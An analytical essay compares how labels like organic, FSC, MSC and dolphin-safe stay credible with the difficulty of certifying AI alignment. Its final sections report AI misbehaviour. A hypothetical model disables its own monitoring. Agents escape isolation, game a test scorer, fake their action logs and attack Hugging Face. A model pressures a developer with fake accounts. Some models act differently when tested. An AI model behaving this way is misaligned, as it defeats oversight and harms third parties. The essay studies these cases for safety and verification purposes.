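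A lenient label can also make it easier to resist further demands. NRDC, an American environmental group, complains in *P&G and its Suppliers’ Words Undercut FSC* that Canadian logging companies, their customers and even the government call the country's logging sustainable because so much of it is certified, regardless of the label. Procter & Gamble, which buys over 500,000 tonnes of Canadian wood pulp a year, says it prefers FSC wood, but according to NRDC, the company and its suppliers have praised weaker schemes alongside the FSC. A buyer this large has the staff to read both standards, so it can't claim to be confused as a shopper might. SFI and the Canadian Standards Association, whose scheme PEFC also endorses, had 128 million certified hectares in Canada at the end of 2025, so such a buyer can easily find certified wood without insisting on the stricter FSC label.

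## Why some certifications stayed credible

The labels for organic food, FSC timber, MSC fish and dolphin-safe tuna have all lasted more than two decades, despite fraud, imperfect audits and, in some cases, rival labels with looser standards. Calling such a label credible can mean that buyers trust it, that it deserves trust because nearly all the goods that carry it meet its standard, or merely that it survives because enough producers and shops keep paying for it.

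The reasons a label survived may not be reasons to believe it. Websites kept paying for TRUSTe's privacy seal even though sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Tesco's carbon label, by contrast, used a published method of calculation but didn't last. The British supermarket promised in 2007 to print a carbon footprint on all its products. It gave up in 2012 after labelling about 500 of them, because each footprint took months of work and other retailers hadn't followed.

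### A word that the law reserves

By 1990, American organic food had annual sales of over $1 billion but no national definition. FoodReview's *Congress Mandates National Organic Food Standards* reports that the industry asked for a law. Congress passed one in 1990, and the national rules took full effect in 2002. Since then, businesses that sell more than $5,000 of organic products a year have needed certification to call them organic. The EU has regulated the use of the word since 1991.

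Reserving a word keeps labels with looser standards from using it. The timber industry could launch its own forest label beside the FSC's, but farmers who want to use more pesticides can't launch a less strict "organic" label. They have to invent another name and persuade shoppers that it means something.

The word "natural" shows what can happen when a label has no legal definition. The US Food and Drug Administration has long relied on an informal policy that natural food has nothing artificial or synthetic added. The policy doesn't cover how farmers grew the ingredients, so a breakfast cereal made from heavily sprayed wheat can be called natural. Shoppers have sued companies over the word, and PepsiCo agreed in 2013 to pay $9 million to settle one case about its Naked juices. Such settlements compensate some buyers but don't define the word for other companies. Food labeled "natural" still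 sells well, so a label can attract customers without legal protection.

The comparison is imperfect because organic farmers already had standards and private certifiers before 1990. The law may have succeeded because there was an established system to protect.

Some organic farmers think government control has weakened the standard. They point first to 1997, when USDA published draft rules that could have allowed genetically modified crops, irradiation and sewage sludge. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them critical, and excluded all three. In 2005 Arthur Harvey, a blueberry farmer from Maine, won a court ruling that the 1990 law did not allow synthetic ingredients in processed organic food. Congress changed the law later that year to permit them.

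The longest dispute is about hydroponics, growing plants in nutrient solutions without soil. USDA allows certifiers to approve hydroponic crops, and an appeals court upheld that policy in 2022. EU rules generally require organic crops to grow in soil. American farmers who agree with the EU founded the Real Organic Project, which has offered an additional label since 2018 to certified farms that meet stricter rules.

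The US government has also tightened the organic standard. Since 2010, organic cattle have had to graze for at least 120 days a year. USDA withdrew a set of animal welfare rules in 2018 but later adopted a new version, and producers have had to follow most of it since January 2025. Existing egg farms have until 2029 to provide the required outdoor space.

This record suggests that the law has protected the word "organic" against outsiders and moved the argument over how strict the standard should be into Congress, the courts and USDA. It did little to ensure that certificates were accurate. Randy Constant, for example, sold ordinary grain as organic for seven years.

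### What makes tuna dolphin-safe

American law controls the dolphin-safe label even more tightly. The *Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act*, passed by Congress in 1990 and amended since, bars sellers from using the phrase "dolphin safe", or any symbol suggesting the same thing, on tuna that fails the legal definition. Tuna that carries the official mark may not carry any other mark referring to dolphins. Private marks are legal only if no dolphin died or was seriously injured in catching the tuna and a tracking programme as effective as the government's supports the claim, so they cannot compete by setting looser standards.

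The evidence a canner needs depends on how and where the crew caught the tuna. A purse seine is a large net that closes around a school of fish.

| Fishing method and place | Who must vouch for the tuna |
|---|---|
| Driftnets on the high seas | Nobody can, because the label is banned |
| Large purse seine vessels, eastern tropical Pacific | The captain and an approved observer who was aboard for the whole trip |
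| Purse seines elsewhere, where officials find that tuna and dolphins regularly swim together | The captain and an observer |
| Purse seines in most other places | The captain |

The definition still applies after a long court fight. In 1997 Congress made part of it depend on a scientific finding by the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary found that chasing and encircling dolphins was not significantly harming their depleted populations, tuna caught that way could carry the label as long as no dolphin died or was badly hurt. The department made that finding in 1999 and again in 2002. Environmental groups sued both times and won, and an appeals court ruling in 2007 left the stricter definition in place.

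Mexico, whose fleet continued to encircle dolphins, challenged the label at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its complaint had some force, since the rules required observers in the waters where Mexico fished but accepted a captain's statement almost everywhere else. The WTO ruled against the United States several times. Watson (2015), of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the labels a fraud that protected a few large brands, although he said about 98% of canned tuna carried them.

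The United States could have complied by relaxing the rules for Mexico, but it instead added paperwork and training for captains in other fisheries through NOAA's *Enhanced Document Requirements and Captain Training Requirements*. The WTO's appeal judges accepted the revised rules in December 2018. Litigation by an opponent of the label therefore improved the checks where they were weakest, although trained captains still have an interest in what they report.

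Earth Island Institute, the campaign group behind much of the litigation, argues that the dolphin-safe label succeeded because it "paired clear rules with verification and consequences". NOAA Fisheries' *Dolphin-Safe Tuna* describes a verification programme that monitors every American cannery and all tuna imports.

The label's effect on dolphin deaths is less certain. Recorded deaths in the eastern tropical Pacific fell from about 50,000 in 1990 to under 4,000 in 1993. But in 1992 the fishing nations agreed to limit dolphin deaths for each vessel, with observers to count them, and those limits also applied to boats whose tuna could never carry the label. The label probably helped get governments to negotiate, but it can't explain the whole fall in deaths.

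### Dividing power inside the FSC

No government defines "FSC-certified". The Forest Stewardship Council's constitution protects it against capture by the timber trade. According to FSC's *Governance*, its more than 1,000 members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from the global North and South have half the votes each. The FSC's voting rules require a motion to win a majority in every chamber and two-thirds of all votes.

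Any chamber can therefore block a change that the other two support unanimously. This should stop the industry from weakening the standard, but it also lets the industry block fixes to it. Both happened at the assembly in Bali in October 2022, which the investigative group Earthsight described in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*.

| Proposal in 2022 | Share of all votes in favour | Outcome |
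|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tracing of certified wood | 74% | Blocked by the economic chamber, 54 to 46 |
| No advertising of a chain-of-custody certificate by firms that handle no certified wood | 69% | Blocked by the economic chamber, where 74% voted against |
| A way to expel members who signed a critical open letter | not given | Blocked by the environmental and social chambers, though 73% of the economic chamber supported it |
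| Certification of plantations that replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020 | a large majority in every chamber | Passed |

The tracing motion would have passed if 5% of the economic chamber had voted differently. But without the chambers, an industry majority might have been able to expel its critics.

Ninety percent of the environmental chamber voted to admit plantations on recently cleared land, so the dispute wasn't simply between industry and environmentalists. The change looks like a weaker standard, and the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against it, but supporters hoped that companies seeking certificates would compensate the communities they had harmed.

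The FSC's chambers can only balance each other if critics remain members. Greenpeace helped found the FSC but left in March 2018. Greenpeace International (2018) said it was no longer confident that the FSC alone could consistently guarantee enough protection, especially in countries with weak governance. It also wanted certification schemes to publish maps and assessment reports so that outsiders could check them. Several national Greenpeace offices remained members (FSC, 2018). Greenpeace International still advised companies that needed new wood fibre to choose 100% FSC and do extra checks of their own, which means it judged the alternatives to be worse.

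Earthsight adds that many of the environmental groups that founded the FSC have left. Each departure removes a vote for stricter rules, so the environmental chamber may become easier to satisfy. But certified area kept growing until the war in Ukraine, which suggests that most buyers either didn't notice Greenpeace's departure or didn't mind.

FSC members returned to tracing at their assembly in Panama in October 2025, when they voted for a "roadmap" towards a digital system for checking volumes (FSC, 2025). FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* describes this as laying the groundwork, so companies don't have to use such a system yet. The agenda in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) also included motions on strengthening the integrity of certification and on the expertise and oversight of auditors, but these are not on the announced list of motions that passed.

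### Separate bodies for the standard, the audit and the oversight

If the organisation that wrote a standard also sold the certificates, it would lose a fee each time it refused an applicant. Most respected schemes therefore have separate organisations handle standard setting, certification and accreditation. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which Unilever and the environmental group WWF founded in 1997, is the usual model.

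An MSC certifier scores a fishery out of 100 on more than two dozen indicators. The fishery must score at least 60 on each one and average at least 80 under each of three headings: fish stocks, the ecosystem and management. Groups that took part in the assessment can then object. An independent adjudicator with legal training hears the objection and can send the assessment back to the certifier, but doesn't rescore the fishery. The objector therefore has to show that the certifier made a serious procedural error or gave a score that no reasonable certifier could have given, not just that another expert would have scored the fishery lower.

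Few objections succeed. When Claire Christian and colleagues reviewed the first 19 in 2013, only one had prevented a certification. They concluded that the standard left certifiers and adjudicators too much discretion. In 2020 WWF itself objected to the certification of a Japanese bluefin tuna fishery and lost. The low success rate alone doesn't show whether the procedure works, because some objections led to extra conditions and certifiers may work more carefully when they expect objections.

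The MSC has also lost large fisheries. Certifiers suspended the certificates for north-east Atlantic mackerel in 2019, after scientists reported a decline in the stock. They suspended those for Atlantic herring and blue whiting at the end of 2020, because governments couldn't agree on how to share the catch. Since the facts in both cases came from public stock assessments and negotiations, a certifier could hardly have overlooked them to please a client.

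Separating the organisations that run a label does not remove the financial ties between them. Fisheries choose and pay their certifiers. The MSC gets most of its income from royalties on labelled products, so it earns more when more fish qualifies. The FSC has a similar weakness one level up, because Assurance Services International (ASI), which accredits its certifiers, works under contract to the FSC, the owner of the label. The FSC assesses ASI every year on sensible measures, such as how many of its planned assessments it completed and how quickly it identified risks to the label, but this does not remove the conflict of interest.

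After a complaint, ASI made a special visit in June and July 2025 to check the work of the certifier SCS and compared SCS's audits with conditions on the ground.

Separating the roles can also leave nobody responsible. In 2023, a federal authority suspended the right of Samise, a Brazilian logging company, to log a government concession. Samise's certifier, Imaflora, kept the company's certificate in January 2024, although its own auditors recommended suspension. When Earthsight asked why, the FSC replied in its *Company Response* (2026) that such decisions belong to certifiers. It added that companies have no specific duty to report government sanctions to their certifier. Greenex, a Brazilian exporter, has held a certificate since 2016 and received 81 fines since 2010 for exporting timber without environmental authorisation, according to Mongabay's *Dutch importers linked to suspect Amazon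 timber, investigation finds* (2026).

FSC members have known for years that having companies pay their certifiers directly is a problem. A 2017 motion led to a report on the effects of this arrangement. Earthsight, which saw the report, writes that the report acknowledged the threat and recommended more research. The FSC worried that reform would raise costs and drive companies away, and did not pursue it. Isman's estimates suggest that the worry is partly justified, but that the FSC could be considerably stricter before departures outweighed the gains.

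### What large buyers can do

A retailer that insists on one label gives producers a strong reason to keep it. The FSC cut ties with Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), an Indonesian company, in 2007 after revelations about destructive forestry. Staples, Woolworths and Walmart stopped buying from APP, and the loss was an estimated $300 million in one year, according to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper*. No fine in the organic grain cases was nearly as large. The retailers were also reacting to the revelations, so some of them might have left APP even if the FSC had not acted.

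Nearly two decades later, APP is still trying to return. The FSC requires it to make amends for past harm first, and restarted that process in July 2025 after a six-month suspension. According to FSC's *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy*, it did so because affected people wanted faster restoration. Thirteen NGOs protested that the FSC had not finished its legal review of which companies APP's owners control. APP's rival APRIL is further from returning, because the FSC kept APRIL's process suspended over its plans to buy wood from companies reported to have cleared forest after 2020 (FSC, 2026). Two of the world's largest paper producers evidently think the label is worth years of negotiation, and the FSC has been willing to make at least one of them wait.

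Buyers also reacted quickly in the lobster trade. When certifiers suspended the MSC certificate for Maine lobster in late 2022 over the danger that fishing lines posed to right whales, Whole Foods announced that it would stop buying the lobster.

Governments are less able to favour one label. Public authorities in the EU may ask for a particular label in a contract but must accept others with equivalent requirements. The British government has accepted timber certified by either FSC or PEFC for its own purchases. Public procurement supports certification in general, and may help a lenient scheme as much as a strict one if officials judge them equivalent.

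Buyers that commit to buying only certified goods may also stop checking the goods themselves. Mongabay reports that Dutch importers that advertise their reliance on FSC wood accounted for more than 90% of Greenex's sales to the Netherlands. Earthsight's *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber* links two of the country's suppliers to the Samise concession. A company that had promised to buy legal timber and had to confirm the legality itself might have looked up the fines.

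### Outsiders who look, and certificates that end

As with the organic grain fraud, much of what is known about false FSC claims came from people outside the ordinary annual audit. The FSC and ASI now also run investigations called transaction verification loops, which compare the sales and purchase records of all the linked companies in a supply chain, while a certifier who audits one company sees only that company's books. FSC (2026) describes a Chinese exporter that told its certifier it had made no sales of FSC material between 2020 and July 2024, while selling plywood to customers as certified.

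| Investigation | Result |
|---|---|
| Timber companies in Ukraine | Certificates of 29 organisations terminated |
| Birch plywood, October 2025 | Four companies blocked |
| Birch plywood, May 2026 | Four more blocked |
| Forests in Vietnam | Six certificates terminated; blocking recommended for three companies and under consideration for a fourth |

A "blocked" company can't simply return with a new certificate. In a reply that Earthsight published, FSC traces this status to the Ukrainian cases. FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* (2025) mentions forged documents and deliberate obstruction.

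These numbers are small beside the tens of thousands of companies with FSC certificates, and they are hard to interpret. Eight blocked plywood traders could mean that fraud is rare, or that investigators looked at only one product. More withdrawals next year could come from worse behaviour or better detection. The Vietnamese figures also exclude companies that gave up their certificates during the investigation, some possibly to avoid scrutiny, according to FSC's *Final results of the Vietnam Forest Management investigation*.

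Exposure is also slow. Samise's certificate ended in March 2026, more than two years after auditors had recommended suspension and six days before the FSC replied to Earthsight's questions. The FSC didn't say why it ended. Imaflora's *Company Response* (2026) confirms only that Imaflora no longer audits Samise. In June, the FSC (2026) referred a critical report on companies' reporting duties and certifiers' diligence to ASI for investigation.

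Campaigners can also challenge a scheme's claims. Friends of the Earth complained to Britain's advertising regulator about PEFC, the FSC's rival, after finding that timber certified under a Malaysian scheme could still be associated with deforestation and violations of Indigenous people's rights. PEFC's British website had stated that certification "proves" facts about the timber. Speare-Cole (2026) reports in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* that PEFC agreed to revise its claims. The agreement gave buyers a more accurate description of the label without changing conditions in the forest.

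Watchdogs have their own biases. They raise money by exposing well-known names, so a small label may go unexamined for decades. They also depend on evidence that outsiders can get, such as satellite images, customs data and court records, all of which are better at revealing deforestation than the underpayment of pickers.

### Growers who do without a label

Some producers earn trust without certification. Holland's *Lending credence* cites a 2001 study in which more than half of California's organic growers had no certificate, and a later survey in which about 40% of those in Texas had none. The Californian study predates the national rules, so the share may be lower today. Economists would expect these growers to want the organic premium. To explain their choice, Holland uses a model in which growers care about how they farm as well as what they earn, and customers may trust the grower,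 the certificate, both or neither.

In the coffee example, buyers who believe an unlabelled grower's claim with probability *t* pay 10 + 5*t* for a packet that costs her 12. Her profit is 5*t* − 2 without a label and 2 with one, so certification pays only if *t* is below 80%. If buyers believe just 83% of labels, as in the example of lax auditors, a labelled packet earns her 1.15 and the threshold drops to 63%. Lax audits therefore drive out the certified growers whose customers trust them most, and these growers are probably among the most honest.

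In Holland's model, certification improves the practices of growers who would otherwise fall short of the standard, but doesn't change how growers farm if they already exceed it.

Direct trust works at a farm stall, where the same people come every week and can ask to see the field. A roaster in another country has no such relationship with the grower, who still has an incentive to lie. American growers with more than $5,000 a year in organic sales also can't use the word "organic" without certification, however well their customers know them.

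Large companies have tried to replace outside labels with their own brands. In 2016 Cadbury announced that its own Cocoa Life programme would replace the Fairtrade mark on its chocolate bars, and in 2017 Sainsbury's moved its own-brand tea from Fairtrade to a scheme it called "Fairly Traded". These cases show that a big buyer can drop a label when it chooses. A company may well know its supply chain better than a certifier does, but its reputation protects shoppers only if journalists or campaigners check its promises.

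### The schemes that disappeared

Nearly all the research on credible labels is about the ones that lasted. Suppose 100 schemes start, 60 of them divide power between chambers, and chambers have no effect on survival. If 10 schemes survive, about 6 of them will have chambers. A researcher who studies only the survivors may conclude that chambers help schemes survive, because she never sees the roughly 54 schemes that had them and failed.

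Failed schemes are hard to count, because a label that a few shops tried for two years may have left no record. Nobody appears to have tracked all the labels launched in one period and compared the governing rules of those that survived with those that failed.

Some schemes may even survive because they are lax. Tesco's label failed because it took so much work. A scheme that costs producers little and rarely withdraws a certificate will be able to pay its staff more easily than one that keeps expelling the producers who fund it.

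### Ranking the explanations

The table ranks the six explanations by the strength of the evidence, from strongest to weakest.

| Explanation | Best evidence for it | Main weakness of that evidence | What it mostly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders re-check, and failures have consequences | The Gujarat experiment; the grain and plywood cases | The experiment tested pollution audits, along with other changes | Deserving trust |
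| Law reserves a word | "Organic" compared with "natural" | Organic farming had standards before the law | A stable meaning, survival |
| Law and litigation fix one definition | Dolphin-safe tuna, after three decades of challenges | One product; limits on dolphin deaths came at the same time | A stable meaning |
| Large buyers insist on a label | APP's loss of customers | One estimate, in the middle of a scandal | Survival |
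| Separate bodies set, audit and oversee | MSC suspensions | The facts were public, so leniency was difficult anyway | Deserving trust, weakly |
| Chambers divide power | The vote against expelling critics | The same chambers blocked tracing | Survival, perhaps |

Re-checks are listed first because only they have experimental support. The Gujarat experiment also counts against separation as most schemes practise it, because the lenient auditors there were legally independent firms.

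The two legal explanations could be ranked in the opposite order. The organic case has the better comparison, but the dolphin-safe law has withstood more direct attacks, and its checks cover a whole market. Neither case shows that the law made producers honest.

Credibility can also mean that buyers trust the label, but there is no good evidence that any of the six safeguards increased that trust. Buyers in the shop experiments seemed to trust labels without examining them, so few are likely to have known about the safeguards. If the FSC builds the volume-checking system its members voted for in 2025, researchers could compare false claims before and after, and find out whether customers noticed.

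## Whether AI alignment is an attribute buyers cannot check

Independent re-checks have the best evidence of any safeguard behind labels, but they work only if the checkers know what to measure. In Gujarat, the second team could put its own probe in the same chimney. It is much less clear what a second team would measure in an AI system to find out whether it has the goals its developers and users intended.

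Alignment does look like a credence attribute, something a buyer can't judge even after using the product. The argument has four steps:

1. A customer sees how well an AI system performs its tasks, but not what its goals are.
2. Ordinary use doesn't reveal how the system would act in rare or high-stakes situations.
3. An aligned system and one that merely appears aligned therefore sell at the same price.
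4. So the market rewards alignment only if someone else verifies it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies similar reasoning to the safety of AI in general. Consumers can't evaluate aviation software directly, and complex AI models will be no easier to evaluate. If consumers can't tell how risky a system is, they can't adjust what they pay for it. They could wait to see which systems fail after release, but that could expose them and everyone else to the failures.

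### Two systems that differ in one situation

Imagine two AI systems, A and B, that write software for companies. They behave identically in every test and for every customer. They differ only when they find the password to the program that monitors them and nobody is likely to check the logs soon. A reports finding the password, while B uses it to switch off the monitoring.

Suppose customers pay 100 a month for either of two AI systems, A and B, because they can't tell them apart. A costs 80 to supply and B costs 70, because B's developer skipped several months of safety work. A's developer earns 20 and B's earns 30. If B's developer cuts its price to 79, A's developer can't match it without losing money. Customers might pay 15 more for A if they could tell the difference. Neither developer has to be lying, since B's may believe its system is as good as A.

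If the situation arises once in 10 million tasks, a company that gives B 1,000 tasks a day will wait an average of 27 years for it to occur. But if B's customers together give it 100 million tasks a day, B switches off its monitoring about ten times a day. Someone who could examine all the customers' records might soon discover this.

The developer could also stage the situation. To be 95% confident that B misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10 million cases, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. At 10 cents a trial, that would cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford.

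This works only if the system treats a staged situation like a real one. If B leaves the password alone whenever a situation looks like a test, it will pass all 30 million trials. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that it may be difficult to provide useful bounds on whether an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) will ever violate a safety constraint.

Testers have already faced this ambiguity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's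 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, which would make the newer models more like A, or from recognising the test, in which case they could still be like B.

### What customers find out through use

Users notice some misalignment quickly. A programmer who asks an AI system to fix a bug may find that it has deleted the test that revealed the bug. She can switch to another system, just as she would change brands after buying stale coffee. To this extent, alignment is an experience attribute, and developers have a commercial reason to improve it.

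People learn from this kind of experience, though imperfectly. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports an experiment with AI systems whose quality was hidden. Over time, participants adjusted their reliance on the systems in the right direction, but they still used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common.

A much more serious failure came to light in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research.

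The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that required them to break into programs and retrieve secret codes. Each was in a supposedly isolated environment, but on 8 July one agent, having concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately, set up a message board that the others could reach. Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its codes, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. They then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheating.

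About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some also practised faking the record of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs, though the ones the investigators found were small, easily noticed trials.

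It is unclear whether OpenAI lost customers as a result. The investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Even a reliable count of customers who left would be hard to interpret, because companies also change supplier when a competitor offers a better or cheaper model.

The incident also gave customers little reason to prefer one product over another. An internal research model did most of the hacking, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that OpenAI told METR it didn't intend the research model for production. Customers learned something about OpenAI's precautions but little about the system they were paying for. OpenAI concluded in its own report that its current monitoring, which wasn't running at the time, would have caught the first signs more than a day before the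 break-in.

A customer could not easily avoid the problem by switching to another AI company, either. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies. Benton (2026), who was about to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but thinks this is partly luck.

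Even developers can miss misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

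So customers can learn about misalignment that is frequent and visible, and the argument that buyers cannot check alignment applies to the rest. Commercial pressure could make the rest harder to spot, because if developers correct only the faults that customers complain about, buyers will have less reason to suspect a system like B.

### Rewards without verification

The fourth step, that alignment pays only if someone verifies it, is too strong. Customers notice part of it themselves, and developers may also invest in alignment because they care about it or because they are liable for harm. Benton doubts that goodwill is enough, since competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

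A company can also try to show that it cares by giving something up. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists decisions that he says were commercially costly and improved safety. They include using strict filters against biological misuse and delaying the Mythos model. Amodei concedes that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial and doesn't suspect a scheme, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

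Sacrifices like these are evidence about the company's intentions, which matter because customers can't watch its researchers at work. But a company with excellent intentions can still build B by accident, whereas a farmer who intends to avoid pesticides can do so by not spraying them.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's models

The most serious objection to the analogy is that organic inspectors have established ways to check a farm, such as walking the fields, testing the soil and comparing the harvest with the seed the farmer bought. There is no agreed test of alignment, so it's unclear what an inspector of AI systems should do.

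Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides hidden misalignment into two kinds. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour generally, and the report calls a severe, undetected case very unlikely. "Context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in some situations. For this kind, the report claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

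Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report.

On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

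METR's main reason for reassurance rests on the limits of what AI models can do, much as an organic inspector might conclude that a farmer probably hasn't used a banned pesticide because he doesn't own a sprayer. The inspector's reason is good until the farmer buys a sprayer, and METR's will weaken if AI companies succeed in their efforts to make models more capable.

METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its report, so METR did not test the models. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

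METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, so at least in that case it avoided the familiar problem of certifiers being paid by the companies they assess. But the companies decide what METR may see and publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

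More access would help, but there would still be no reliable test for alignment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident, writes that researchers have "no settled methods" for finding out whether more capable AI systems would work against the people overseeing them. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra (2026) also argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to focus on producing and publishing concrete evidence, much as scientists do in a young field.

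### Reading a model from the inside

If a system behaves well only during tests, its internal activity might still reveal this. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from that activity rather than from its behavior.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, but this has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of the team explains that it now focuses more on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is proving more tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

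The need for them is growing because the easier method may be getting worse. That method is to look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how well they work.

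Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Neel Nanda, who works on that team, is optimistic about using interpretability tools to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

That is useful for an investigator but awkward for a certifier, who has to vouch for systems in which nobody has found a problem. Pesticide tests have a similar weakness, but an organic inspector can also check receipts and spraying records, which document the farming practices the label certifies.

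### Costly checks and unknown checks

Shoppers can't check whether a coffee field was sprayed or whether an AI system is aligned, but for different reasons. Inspecting the field costs more than one shopper would spend. If a million shoppers each pay a few cents more for labeled coffee, an inspector can check it for them. More money would also buy more tests of an AI system, but nobody knows which results would show that it is aligned.

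| Attribute | Does the producer know? | Can a well-funded outsider find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide residue in a packet of coffee | Only if someone tests it | Yes, with a laboratory test |
| Whether a farmer sprayed a field | Yes | Usually, with visits and records |
| How much safety testing an AI company did | Yes | Yes, with access to its records |
| How an AI system behaves in a particular test | Yes, after running it | Yes, with access to the system |
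| Whether it would behave well in situations nobody can stage convincingly | No | Nobody yet knows how |

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between "credence attributes" and "Potemkin attributes". Outsiders can discover a credence attribute, such as whether an AI system is biased, only through repeated observations or at great cost. They can't discover a Potemkin attribute, such as how extensively a company tested its system, without inside information. On these definitions, the history of a coffee field is a Potemkin attribute.

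A certifier can deal with both by collecting enough data or getting inside access. Neither data nor access solves the problem in the last row of the table, because insiders don't know the answer either. Cihon and colleagues warned that methods for verifying safety were still under development, and five years later Cotra finds no settled methods.

In Akerlof's market, the owner of a used car knows whether it is any good. An AI developer knows how much care it took with alignment, but not whether the care worked. Heavy penalties can deter a farmer from lying about pesticides or a developer from lying about its testing, but they can't make the developer disclose something it doesn't know.

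Nobody can say how reliable an alignment check is. Re-checks in Gujarat showed that auditors hired by the plants passed 65% of the readings that were over the limit. To calculate the same figure for alignment, researchers would need to know which of the systems that passed were misaligned. They can deliberately train models to misbehave and count how many a method catches, but accidental misalignment may look different.

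In the experiment on AI systems of hidden quality, even partial disclosure made people less likely to choose the bad ones. The researchers could disclose quality because they knew which systems were bad, so the result is encouraging for attributes someone can measure, such as accuracy.

Nobody yet knows how to check reliably whether an AI is aligned. If somebody invents a method, even an expensive one, the economics of labels would apply much more directly, and the main questions would be who pays for the check and whether the checker is honest. Until then, a certifier can verify that a company ran certain tests and got good results, but not that the AI is aligned. A buyer who takes the certificate as proof of alignment has been misled, even if everything on it is true.

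### Where the comparison with farms and forests breaks down

An AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a field under inspection can't do. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, because their software detected official tests and cut emissions during them. However, engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could compare the test results with emissions on the road. An AI system could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that this might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The possibility of such behaviour strengthens the claim that buyers can't check alignment, but it also gives less reason to expect audits to solve the problem as they can on a farm.

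The analogy is also weaker because AI models change faster than farms. Last year's inspection of a coffee field is still a fair guide to the field this year, but a certificate for one AI model may be out of date before many customers have read it. METR's October review concerned a report covering February to July, and by early December Lindsey was describing a newer Claude model that could do much more of its reasoning out of sight.

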